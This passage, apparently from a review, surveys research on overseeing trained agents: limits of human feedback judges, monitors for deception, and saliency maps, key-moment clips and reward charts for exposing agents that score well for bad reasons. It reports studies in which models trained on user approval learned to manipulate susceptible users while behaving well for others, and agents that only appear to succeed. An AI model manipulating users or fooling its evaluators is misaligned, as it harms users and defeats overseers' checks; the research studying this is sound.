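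The critics accept that training a model on approval rewards it for misleading people, and they consider the danger greater when the approval comes from users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users, and even when only 2 per cent were susceptible, they learned to identify those users and behave well with everyone else. Anyone checking a random sample of conversations would probably have missed the manipulation. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering.

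### The limits of human judges

In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) list the ways human judges fall short. They call a problem tractable if better methods could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if solving it would require something other than RLHF.

| Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|
| Judges may be unrepresentative, biased or malicious | People can't evaluate difficult tasks well |
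| They make mistakes when they lack time, attention or care | People can be misled, so agents can exploit their judgements |
| They may see only part of what happened | Good feedback costs more, so budgets force a compromise |

Casper and colleagues use the robot hand as an example of a partial view, a problem they consider tractable. But the hand also misled people, which they consider a fundamental problem. The white lines corrected the view and stopped one trick, while training still rewarded anything else that looked like a grasp. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between tractable and fundamental problems is not sharp.

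More recent studies question whether people's answers reflect stable preferences. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's choices between pieces of text, and 91 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent judges from existing data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Giving judges a better view or an explanation of the agent would not directly solve this problem, because it concerns what the judges want.

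### Better views, more time and more help

The white lines suggest that overseers may just need to see more, take longer or get help, and may not need to understand the agent at all.

The strongest evidence is for giving judges a better view. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let judges see the consequences of a chatbot's advice before giving feedback. The chatbot advises shoppers who can't see the products' features. If it falsely tells someone that a television has the resolution they want, they leave satisfied and discover the truth later. A language model therefore simulates the purchase and its outcome before the judge rates the conversation. The simulation can contain errors, but the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes because its claims don't affect the simulated outcome.

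Liang and colleagues used a language model as the judge during training, then tested the chatbots on 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the ordinary chatbot slightly higher, at 3.74 out of 5 against 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers had learned whether the product met their needs, the ordinary chatbot's average rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64 per cent for the ordinary chatbot and 23 per cent for the other.

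Automated judges of robots also depend on what the camera shows. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) compares models that classify a robot's attempt as successful, partly successful or failed. Two earlier reward models that used one camera were right less than 40 per cent of the time, mainly because they failed to track hidden objects. The paper's own model, which combines several views, was right about 92 per cent of the time, compared with around 83 per cent for GPT-5. The models also differed in training, so the cameras don't explain the whole gap.

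*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) isolates the camera's effect by showing the same run from two angles. A robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer, and one camera can't see it go in. Most of the automated judges gave credit only from the clear angle, which is underestimation in Lang's terms. In another run, the robot dropped a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna counted this as progress. These are single examples, but the second suggests that a judge can misjudge the decisive moment even when it sees it.

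All of these remedies also require someone to know what the judge is missing. OpenAI's researchers could add depth lines because they had noticed that the hand only appeared to grasp the object.

More time helps with some tasks. The correct answers to Wen's passage questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people can evidently answer them if they read carefully. But Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people judging summaries had unlimited time and still missed more than half of the critical errors.

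An AI model can also inspect what people don't have time to read. Li and colleagues train a monitor that reads the full record of an agent's run and reports any deception it finds. A separate model, the verifier, checks the report against the record, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. The agent no longer benefits from deception once the expected penalty exceeds the advantage gained. In the invented example, an average penalty above 0.55 would make hovering worth less than grasping. On a simulated shopping task, the method raised success without deception by up to 39.8 per cent over the best alternative, and the gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. The theoretical guarantee holds only if the verifier's own errors are small enough.

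Help for human judges has done less well. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as detecting lies and spotting unsafe plans. Without help, the majority answer of three people was right 62.5 per cent of the time, about as often as the AI model Claude Sonnet. But on 12.7 per cent of all items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so they could have corrected it.

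Some people then got help from an AI model, either Sonnet, which suggested up to three answers with reasons, or Gemini, which divided the task into parts and filled in those it was confident about. Overall accuracy barely changed, at 61.7 and 64.5 per cent. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent with Sonnet's help. On those that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent with Gemini's. In one set of tasks, people recognised 81.2 and 84.9 per cent of the unsafe plans with help, compared with 89.7 per cent without it.

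Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish cause and effect. An earlier study, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), had broadly similar results, though it found no such fall. On 122 difficult items, showing people an AI model's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

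Suggesting several answers was supposed to help people notice when the model's first choice was wrong. Shi and colleagues shuffled the suggestions and hid the model's confidence so that people wouldn't simply defer to it. Even so, in the lie-detection tasks, when Sonnet's first choice was wrong and another suggestion was right, only 11 per cent of those who picked a suggestion picked the right one.

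## Atari agents and saliency maps: seeing what an agent looks at

A saliency map marks the parts of an agent's input that its choice depends on. This gives people information about the agent itself, whereas the AI assistants in Shi's study gave them a second opinion on whatever they were judging. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made saliency maps for agents that play Atari video games and tested whether the maps help people recognise an agent that plays well for a bad reason.

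### Blurring the screen one patch at a time

If an agent relies on the ball, blurring the ball should change its output. The program therefore blurs a small patch of the screen, runs the agent's network on the altered image, and measures how much the output changes. It then restores the patch and repeats the process with the next one until it has covered the screen.

For an image I and a patch centred on row i and column j, the altered image is

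Φ(I, i, j) = I × (1 − M) + A × M

Here A is a blurred copy of the whole image, and M is a mask that is highest at the centre of the patch and falls towards 0 further out. The formula applies to each pixel separately. If a bright pixel in the ball has a value of 1 in the original and 0.2 in the blurred copy, and the mask there is 0.5, its new value is 1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6. Blurring removes information while adding very little, whereas the grey squares that some earlier methods used to cover the patch have edges that the network may react to.

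The network gives each action a score, z, and the agent converts the scores into probabilities. The saliency of the patch is half the sum, over all the actions, of the squared changes in score:

S(i, j) = ½ Σ (z(I) − z(Φ(I, i, j)))²

Suppose that a Pong agent can move its paddle up, keep it still or move it down, and that blurring different objects changes its scores as follows. The numbers are invented.

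| Blurred object | Up | Still | Down | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 | |
| Ball | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 1.63 |
| Score display | 1.9 | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.005 |
| Opponent's paddle | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.50 |

Blurring the ball cuts the probability of moving up from 79 to 25 per cent, so the ball clearly matters, while the score display hardly matters. Blurring the opponent's paddle adds 1 to the network's score for every action. This produces a high saliency but leaves all three probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between the action scores. Greydanus and colleagues calculated saliency from these scores because the maps were sharper than with probabilities. A bright patch therefore means that the network's output changed, and usually, but not always, that the agent would have acted differently.

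The researchers placed the patches five pixels apart, so an 80-by-80-pixel screen has 256 patches. Their network also estimates the agent's future reward, so they made a second map showing how much each patch affects that estimate. The technique needs only a network that takes an image as input. Later researchers have also applied saliency maps to reward models.

### What the maps suggested

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming high. But in the saliency maps, almost nothing was salient except the agent's own paddle as the ball approached, and almost nothing except the ball after the winning shot. Since the ball and the opponent move in a fully predictable way, they concluded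 that the agent had instead learned a precise series of moves that beat this particular opponent.

They didn't test this by changing the opponent, and the maps could have another explanation. The network has a memory, and the method blurs only the current frame, so an agent that had been tracking the ball could rely heavily on the ball and still be unaffected by one blurred frame.

In Space Invaders, the researchers couldn't tell from the video whether the agent was aiming at individual aliens or firing into the crowd. The saliency maps highlighted one alien as important to the agent's choice of action, and then to its expected reward just as the shot was about to hit. The researchers took this as evidence that the agent was aiming. Half-trained agents did not show this pattern and seemed to be firing at random.

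In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it and scores quickly. Greydanus and colleagues expected likely tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the far left of the wall became salient quite suddenly and stayed so until the tunnel was finished.

The researchers also made saliency maps for agents that played badly. Their Ms. Pac-Man agent seemed to follow the corridors it had cleared and ignore the ghosts, so they checked the reward and found that the agent was not penalized when a ghost caught it.

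### The hint pixels

To test the method on a case where they knew the answer, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to predict a strong expert agent's moves, and added a few pixels at the top of every frame that encoded the expert's move. These agents could do well by using the hint pixels and ignoring the game. A control group was trained the same way but with random pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself. All the agents reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

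The researchers then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched one agent of each type play Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. After each viewing, they said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that read the hints | 15 | 8 |
| The control agent | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

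Without the maps, more students trusted the cheating agent than the control agent. With the maps, seven more students chose the control agent as more robust, giving it a majority of 18. The students were also asked what information each agent mainly used. Before seeing the maps, 21 thought the cheating agent relied on the ball, and afterwards 21 named the hint pixels. At least three students therefore recognized that the cheating agent used the hint pixels but still did not choose the control agent as more robust.

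This comes close to the test an explanation for overseers should pass, because the behaviour looked the same and the maps changed how people judged it. But the study was small, covering only one pair of agents in one game, and 13 of the 31 students still didn't pick the right agent after seeing the maps. Everyone saw the maps second, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice. Later user studies combined maps with other kinds of explanation.

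The hint pixels also made the task unusually easy. A good player has no reason to look at them, so seeing them highlighted in a saliency map is enough to show that something is wrong. A bad reason is much harder to spot when it involves an object that a good player would also watch.

### Changing the game instead of the picture

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims went beyond describing where the agent was looking and tried to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was more saliency maps. Some claims could hardly be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

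Blurring can't settle such claims about tunnels and enemies because it changes only the pixels, not the state of the game. The game would never produce a screen with one blurred patch, so the network may react to it in ways that reveal little about normal play. Atrey and colleagues instead used Toybox, a version of several Atari games in which researchers can set the position of every object. They changed the game's state and let the game draw the new screen.

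A good intervention changes one thing and preserves the concept that the claim is about. For example, sliding the whole wall sideways keeps the tunnel intact, so if an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the tunnel should be as salient in its new location as it was in the old one. Moving the player would be a poor test of most claims because it also changes the player's distance from everything else.

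Atrey and colleagues trained their own agents and tested three explanations that saliency maps had suggested. The first was that the Breakout agent aims at tunnels. The tunnel became less salient when they moved the wall to the left and more salient when they moved it to the right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the wall did not restore the original pattern. The agent's network was evidently responding to a gap in a particular place, not to tunnels in general. The test measured only saliency, so it doesn't show where the agent would have sent the ball.

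The other two stories came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The score display was often as salient as the player's own character, which suggested that the agent used the score to keep its place on a memorised route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero every few steps, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less reward, to varying degrees, usually because it died early. So the score display did affect the agent's play, which is the simplest reading of the map. But the display's saliency changed over time in almost the same way whatever they did to the score, and changes in saliency were at most weakly correlated with changes in reward, so someone watching the map would not have known when the agent was in trouble.

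In the saliency maps, enemies also seemed to become more salient as they approached the player, as if the agent were watching out for them. Measuring the distances over 1,000 frames was enough to cast doubt on this. One enemy was slightly more salient when near, another was slightly more salient when far away, and the other three showed no reliable pattern. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlation between distance and saliency was close to zero for all five.

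### The opponent's paddle in Pong

A later study of Pong gave a clearer example of a map that is accurate but misleading. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made maps for agents trained with two common algorithms. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible without changing how it played, the agents did no better than random play.

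The computer opponent in Pong is programmed to follow the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle and the height of the ball have a correlation of 99.6 per cent. An agent can therefore play well by lining up its paddle with the opponent's. The saliency map correctly marks the opponent's paddle as important, and a viewer naturally assumes that the agent is watching where its opponent is, as a person would. Saulières describes research in which agents' maps became more like human gaze as training progressed, but the Pong maps also look sensible to people and can still mislead them about how the agent plays.

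Delfosse and colleagues used a different kind of explanation to find the problem. Their agents list the objects on the screen and the distances between them, then choose an action with a decision tree, a readable series of yes-or-no questions. The tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and made little use of the ball. When the researchers removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained the agent, it played well whether the opponent was visible or hidden. An agent can therefore play well without tracking the opponent, so the earlier agents failed because of what they had learned.

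The invisible paddle might have hurt the agents' play simply because it was unfamiliar. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a gentler change in which the opponent stays visible but stops moving after it returns the ball. This makes the game easier, but the agents still play worse. The team made similar changes to 15 Atari games, and most of the changes simplified the task. People improved on 13 of the games, although they always played the altered version last, after more practice. The most robust of the standard agents lost more than half its performance on 10 of the games. Blüml and colleagues argue that altering the game is the only way to expose such shortcuts in an agent that nobody can read directly.

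### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Researchers can still use saliency maps for exploration, as Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend. A map suggests that an agent relies on something, and the researcher turns this into a prediction about the agent's behaviour and tests it with an intervention. The hint-pixel experiment supports this use because the researchers controlled which agents had useful hints. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this was the only case in which Greydanus's group verified its maps.

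Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, took this approach with CoinRun, a game in which the player dodges enemies and buzzsaws to collect a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. They grouped the activity of one layer of the network into a few features, most of which responded to a recognisable kind of object. Their maps showed where each feature was active and whether it raised or lowered the network's estimate of the agent's chance of success. In one frame the estimate fell from 94 to 85 per cent because the network mistook the player's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw.

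If the agent uses the buzzsaw feature to detect buzzsaws, then disabling it should make the agent run into them but leave its other behaviour unchanged. The researchers disabled the feature by editing the network's weights by hand, then ran the agent on 10,000 levels. Failures caused by buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent of levels, while other failures hardly changed. This is much stronger evidence than a map alone. But when the researchers left the network intact and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent failed because of them on 32.20 per cent of levels, so the edited network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the map had missed.

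The maps were also easier to read for some agents than for others. When Hilton and colleagues trained agents on 100 levels, two researchers judged between 4 and 53 per cent of the features interpretable, and the agents completed fewer than two-thirds of new levels. With 100,000 training levels, the researchers judged 70 to 96 per cent interpretable, and the agents completed 99 per cent of new levels. The ratings were subjective, and the team considers the link between interpretability and performance on new levels highly unproven. If the link holds, maps will be least readable for agents that have memorised their training levels, and an overseer would particularly want to catch those agents.

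Even a readable map can suggest the wrong goal. During training in CoinRun, the coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent may be heading for the coin or for the end of the level. Delfosse and colleagues describe how, when other researchers moved the coin, trained agents avoided it and went to the end of the level.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Beylier, Selder and colleagues make the most thorough recent attempt to answer Atrey's criticisms. They add up the saliency inside each object, average it over a fixed set of 50 screens, and track the averages throughout training, rather than interpreting individual pictures. In Breakout, about 60 per cent of the saliency fell on the bricks for agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, two descendants of Q-learning, compared with about 20 per cent for agents trained with two policy-gradient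 algorithms, A2C and PPO. Three of the four algorithms nevertheless reached similar scores.

Judging by these totals, changing the colour of the bricks should hurt the first two groups more, and it did. Their scores fell almost to zero at some points in training, while the other agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display or the wall above the bricks, both of which had little saliency, made no measurable difference to any of the agents. The researchers also built a version of Pong with two balls and gave agents 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. The agents usually went for the ball with the higher saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. In one variant the second ball was worth nothing, but it was still salient and agents sometimes went for it.

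Here the maps predicted something that couldn't be seen in the scores, and the main patterns also appeared with three other ways of computing saliency, including blurring. However, someone has to list the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that totals per object can miss relations such as distances and speeds. The Pong shortcut depended on one such relation, the distance between the two paddles. The researchers also didn't test whether people could judge an agent better with the totals than without them, so the survey of 31 students remains the more direct evidence about oversight.

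*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same logic to the plans of an agent solving a box-pushing puzzle. It uses simple classifiers to read the agent's intended route from its network. When the researchers altered the network's activity to favour a longer route, the decoded plan changed and the agent followed the new one.

Interventions can mislead too. An agent that ignores an object will pass a test that only checks whether irrelevant changes to that object leave its behaviour alone. *PerturBot* (2026), which concerns robots that follow instructions, therefore pairs changes that should not matter with changes that should. One robot learned to avoid distracting objects more often when it had no wrist camera, but it then found the requested object only 48 per cent of the time. A robot trained with the paper's method picked the distracting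 object in 20 per cent of trials and the requested one in 90 per cent. The paper also tested whether robots detected failed grasps. After closing its hand on nothing, a robot with ordinary training went on to lift the empty hand 82 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for one trained with the new method.

Nobody has a complete account of why a trained network acts as it does, so researchers cannot fully check its saliency maps. Maier and colleagues have rebuilt the Atari console itself in a form that saliency methods can analyse, which lets researchers compare a method's answer with the console's known wiring. In Space Invaders, a simple gradient method found that the joystick had no effect on the screen, although it moves the player's cannon. A corrected method attributed the joystick's effect entirely to the cannon. So far they have tested only the console this way, not an agent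 trained to play on it.

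## Game agents explained by key moments and separate rewards: what user studies found

After the small Breakout survey, researchers compared separate groups of people or shuffled the order in which people saw things. They tried two other kinds of explanation, a short film of the agent's most important decisions and a chart that splits the agent's expected reward into parts. Saulières classes such films as explanations of a whole policy and such charts as explanations of a single action.

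The studies measure four outcomes. Prediction is whether people can say what the agent will do next, and agent choice is whether they can pick the better of two agents. Trust is whether they are willing to rely on an agent, for example by letting it play for money for them. Satisfaction is whether they think the explanation was good. Predictions and choices can be right or wrong, but more trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it.

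### Finding the moments that matter

Nobody can watch everything an agent does, and most of it is dull. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour. Their algorithm, which has the same name as the paper, looks for moments when the choice of action makes a big difference. It measures the importance of a situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

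where Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the return from action a, and the maximum and minimum run over all the available actions. Here are two situations from Ms. Pac-Man with invented values.

| Situation | Left | Up | Right | Best minus worst | Best minus second-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction with no ghosts nearby | 410 | 405 | 400 | 10 | 5 |
| Junction with a ghost close on the right | 400 | 390 | 60 | 340 | 10 |

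The algorithm would include the moment next to the ghost in the film because the agent would probably lose a life if it made one wrong move there, whereas any move is fine at the empty junction.

In the experiments, the program ran each agent through 50 games and kept five clips. Whenever a new situation was more important than the least important one saved, the program replaced that clip with a new one. Each clip covered 40 consecutive states, mostly from before the key moment, to give viewers context. The program then skipped the next 50 states so that clips wouldn't overlap.

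Five clips chosen this way may all show the same kind of narrow escape. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new situation with the most similar one already in the film and replaces that clip only if the new situation is more important. An unusual moment can therefore stay in the film even if it is less important than the escapes.

The formula can go wrong when there are many actions. The Atari version of the game has nine joystick positions, several of which do the same thing, and an agent may hardly ever try some of them. Its estimates for those positions can then be arbitrarily low, which makes the worst action's value meaningless. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, therefore subtracted the second-best action's value instead of the worst's. The last column of the table shows a drawback of this change. The ghost hardly affects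 the result because Ms. Pac-Man has two good ways to escape.

Importance also depends on the agent's own estimates. If a badly trained agent hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, the film may leave out that situation, which an overseer would want to see. Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that moments with the largest gaps tend to show the agent at its best, so its method adds other criteria to reveal the agent's limitations. Huber and colleagues report that films made with such criteria helped people recognise where an agent needed more training.

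### Picking the better player

Amir and Amir trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points. Forty people recruited online watched clips of two agents at a time, with the score hidden, and chose one to play on their behalf. Each correct choice earned them 10 cents. Everyone saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips, and clips from the start of the agent's play.

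HIGHLIGHTS multiplied the odds of a correct choice by 2.4 compared with random clips. If people were right 60 per cent of the time with random clips, for example, an effect of that size would raise this to 78 per cent. The odds were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the opening clips. The opening clips misled people who compared the best agent with the worst, apparently because the best agent took more risks early on. One viewer expected it to die first because of its "risky turns".

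In this experiment, the advantage over random clips was clear only for the middle pair, the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. In a second experiment with 48 people, the advantage appeared for all three pairs. For the hardest pair, the two weaker agents, the odds of a correct choice were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the basic version. Viewers often mentioned a clip in which the weakest agent got eaten.

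Six well-chosen clips can show people which agent is more skilful. But the researchers had to hide the score, which would have given away the answer. An overseer who has a trustworthy score doesn't need the clips to judge skill, and the experiment didn't include an agent that scores well for a bad reason, like the Breakout agents that read hints off the screen.

Separate videos of two agents may never show them in comparable situations. *I Don't Think So* (2021) addresses this by building its videos around states where the two agents would act differently. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common baseline. *From Actions to Words* (2025), for example, uses it in a study of written summaries.

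### Splitting a value into its parts

A film shows what an agent does but not what it hopes to gain. Reward decomposition addresses this by keeping the different sources of reward apart during training. Suppose an agent in a war game gains points for damage it deals and loses points for damage it takes. Instead of one estimate for each action, it learns one for each type of reward, and then adds them up:

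Q(s, a) = Q_dealt(s, a) + Q_taken(s, a)

The agent chooses the action with the highest total, as it would without the split.

| Action | Damage dealt | Damage taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the fort | 120 | −70 | 50 |
| Attack the tank | 60 | −15 | 45 |

An overseer who saw only the totals would learn that the agent slightly prefers the fort. The separate rewards show that it expects to do twice as much damage at the fort as at the tank, and to take nearly five times as much. Someone who thinks damage taken should count double can calculate that the fort would then be worth −20 and the tank 30, and conclude that the reward needs changing.

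Researchers first divided an agent's reward into types to speed up learning. As an explanation, a chart of the reward the agent expects from each type has an advantage over saliency maps, because it shows the numbers the agent adds up to make its choice. But someone has to choose types that mean something to people before training begins. The chart also shows only what the agent expects, which may be wrong.

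### Four groups and a simple war game

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared reward charts with saliency maps. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. About four in five had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours.

The researchers built their own game because commercial ones offer too many possible moves. A tank had to attack one of four objects on a map, such as an enemy fort or another tank. It gained points for damaging enemies and lost them for damage to itself or its allies. The agent had learned six separate types of reward over 30,000 games.

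For each of 14 decisions, participants saw the map, predicted which object the agent would attack, and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing more, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At the end, everyone described in writing how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers marked these descriptions against a list of concepts.

People who saw both saliency maps and reward bars wrote significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When Anderson and colleagues pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain (p = 0.086).

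The explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars. This may overstate how much the bars helped, since the researchers had introduced them as the agent's prediction of its future score, and people could get credit for repeating that. Saliency maps seem to have helped people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, as 10 of the 15 people who mentioned this had seen the maps.

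A more impressive result is that the only eight people who spotted a fault in the agent had all seen reward bars. The agent's play looked normal, but it predicted heavy losses from hitting its own allies even when it was attacking an enemy and would not go near them. This happened because its training algorithm learns the value of what the agent does while it is still trying random actions. Some of those actions hit allies, and the estimates still included the resulting losses after the random actions had stopped.

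However, no explanation consistently helped people predict the agent's decisions, and no group got better over the 14 decisions. People made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that decision, so they had to rely on what they had learned from earlier ones. On four of the decisions, at least three-quarters of the people with no explanation were right. On a few counter-intuitive ones, every group did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. In one of these, the agent attacked an enemy elsewhere on the map instead of a tank that was threatening an ally, and 77 per cent of people got it wrong.

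On three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and those with neither did best. In one case, the agent attacked the enemy with the lowest health, which someone with only the map could easily guess. People with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen. They also needed more extra time than maps and bars added separately, even when summed, and ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

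Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one. Their results also show that the choice of test matters, because more explanation improved people's written descriptions but sometimes made their predictions worse.

### Films with maps, and films with bars

Anderson's group chose the 14 decisions themselves, so everyone saw explanations of interesting moments. To find out how much the choice of moments matters, Huber and colleagues made videos of Ms. Pac-Man agents from either random clips or HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, with or without a green saliency map overlaid. They showed each of 133 people one of the four combinations.

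The three agents had different goals. One had learned from the normal game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills (which let Ms. Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a while), and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, losing points for wrong answers, and described its strategy. They then chose the better player from each pair.

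| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Key moments | Key moments with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choice of agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Score for naming important objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5, after describing the agents | 3.17 | 3.12 | 3.63 | 3.52 |

People who saw random clips chose the better agent hardly more often than they would have by chance. Those who saw key moments chose it 70 per cent of the time, and adding maps to the key moments made almost no difference. Adding maps to random clips may have helped, but the evidence is weak (p = 0.062).

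When the clips were random, maps seem to have made people worse at naming important objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got a p-value of 0.965, so a test for harm would have given about 0.035. Nobody had predicted harm, so the result may be due to chance. If the effect is real, people may have taken whatever the map highlighted in an uneventful clip to be the agent's goal.

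The maps' one apparent benefit was in participants' written descriptions of the agents' strategies, which scored 2.13 with key moments and maps, compared with 1.50 with key moments alone (p = 0.088). With the maps, more people noticed that the agents relied mainly on the area around Ms. Pac-Man. The films showed the agents' goals better than the maps did.

Most people didn't mention the maps when they justified their answers. Huber and colleagues think it is hard to follow a map on a moving picture, and even harder to work out what it implies about the agent's play. One participant could see from the map where the agent was looking, but didn't know whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that concentrated on a small area.

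In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested reward bars, which are more explicit, in place of the maps. They used still pictures for the bars because people had struggled with maps on video. Participants had to say which of two rewards an agent prioritised, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. The analysis covers 127 people who judged motorway-driving agents and 159 who judged Ms. Pac-Man agents.

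The bars clearly improved people's answers in both settings. Key moments helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and overall the two together did no better than bars alone. The combination may have helped when an agent's priorities were close. For example, one driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its priorities correctly 55 per cent of the time with bars and key moments, 44 per cent with bars and random moments, 26 per cent with key moments alone, and 18 per cent with random moments alone.

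Septon and colleagues admit that this task may have favored the bars. Someone who wants to know which reward an agent values most can nearly read the answer off a chart of expected rewards. The result is still useful to an overseer with that question, but it doesn't show that the bars would help with prediction, where Anderson's group had found no consistent benefit.

### Did my feedback help?

In all these studies the agent had finished learning. Someone who is still training an agent has the harder task of judging, after each round of feedback, whether the new version is better than the old one. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied this in *Assessing Policy Updates*, with 280 people and an agent that moved around a grid. The agent gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every move.

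In each of five rounds, a person watched the agent and corrected any moves they disliked. The program then looked through a small set of ready-made policies for the one that agreed best with the corrections so far, and offered it as an update. The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. They compared four ways of presenting it:

- a message that the agent had changed, with no film and no chance to refuse
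- the old and new policies side by side on the board where the person had given feedback
- the two policies on a random board
- the two policies on the board where their scores differed most

Suppose someone teaches the agent to fetch blue balls, and the new policy fetches them wherever they are. On the feedback board, the ball lies in the open, and the update gains 4 points. On another board, lava surrounds the ball, so the agent loses 6 points by crossing the lava twice and gains only 4 for the ball. A video of the feedback board would show the improvement but not this loss.

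People who saw the feedback board were best at judging whether the agent had improved on that board, while those who saw the most contrasting board were best at judging whether it had improved on average over 18 different boards. The difference was greatest for updates that made the agent worse overall. People who saw the contrasting board correctly rejected 72.7 per cent of these, compared with 42.0 per cent for those who saw the feedback board.

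Solomon and colleagues attribute the low figure to a bias towards assuming that feedback helps. That bias is probably part of the explanation, since people accepted most of the harmful updates despite the warning. But some of them probably saw a real improvement on the feedback board and wrongly expected it to carry over. They made a reasonable inference from unrepresentative evidence, which isn't quite the same as being biased in favour of their own teaching. In the group that got only a message, 74 per cent of updates improved the agent on the feedback board and 65 per cent improved it overall, so the two results often differed.

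The method that worked used the true reward to find the board with the biggest difference in score, but anyone who has the true reward can simply calculate which policy is better. A practical version would have to work without that reward, looking for boards where the two policies act differently, much as *I Don't Think So* does, and leaving the person to judge which policy is better. I expect some of the benefit would remain, but the experiment doesn't test this.

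### A robot that follows preferences and explains itself

Another way to make an agent easier to understand is to have it behave as people want. *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations* (Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to a robot that learned to cross a grid using Q-learning. Each of the 26 participants placed the obstacles and the goal and stated a preference, such as passing obstacles clockwise or keeping to the north of the map.

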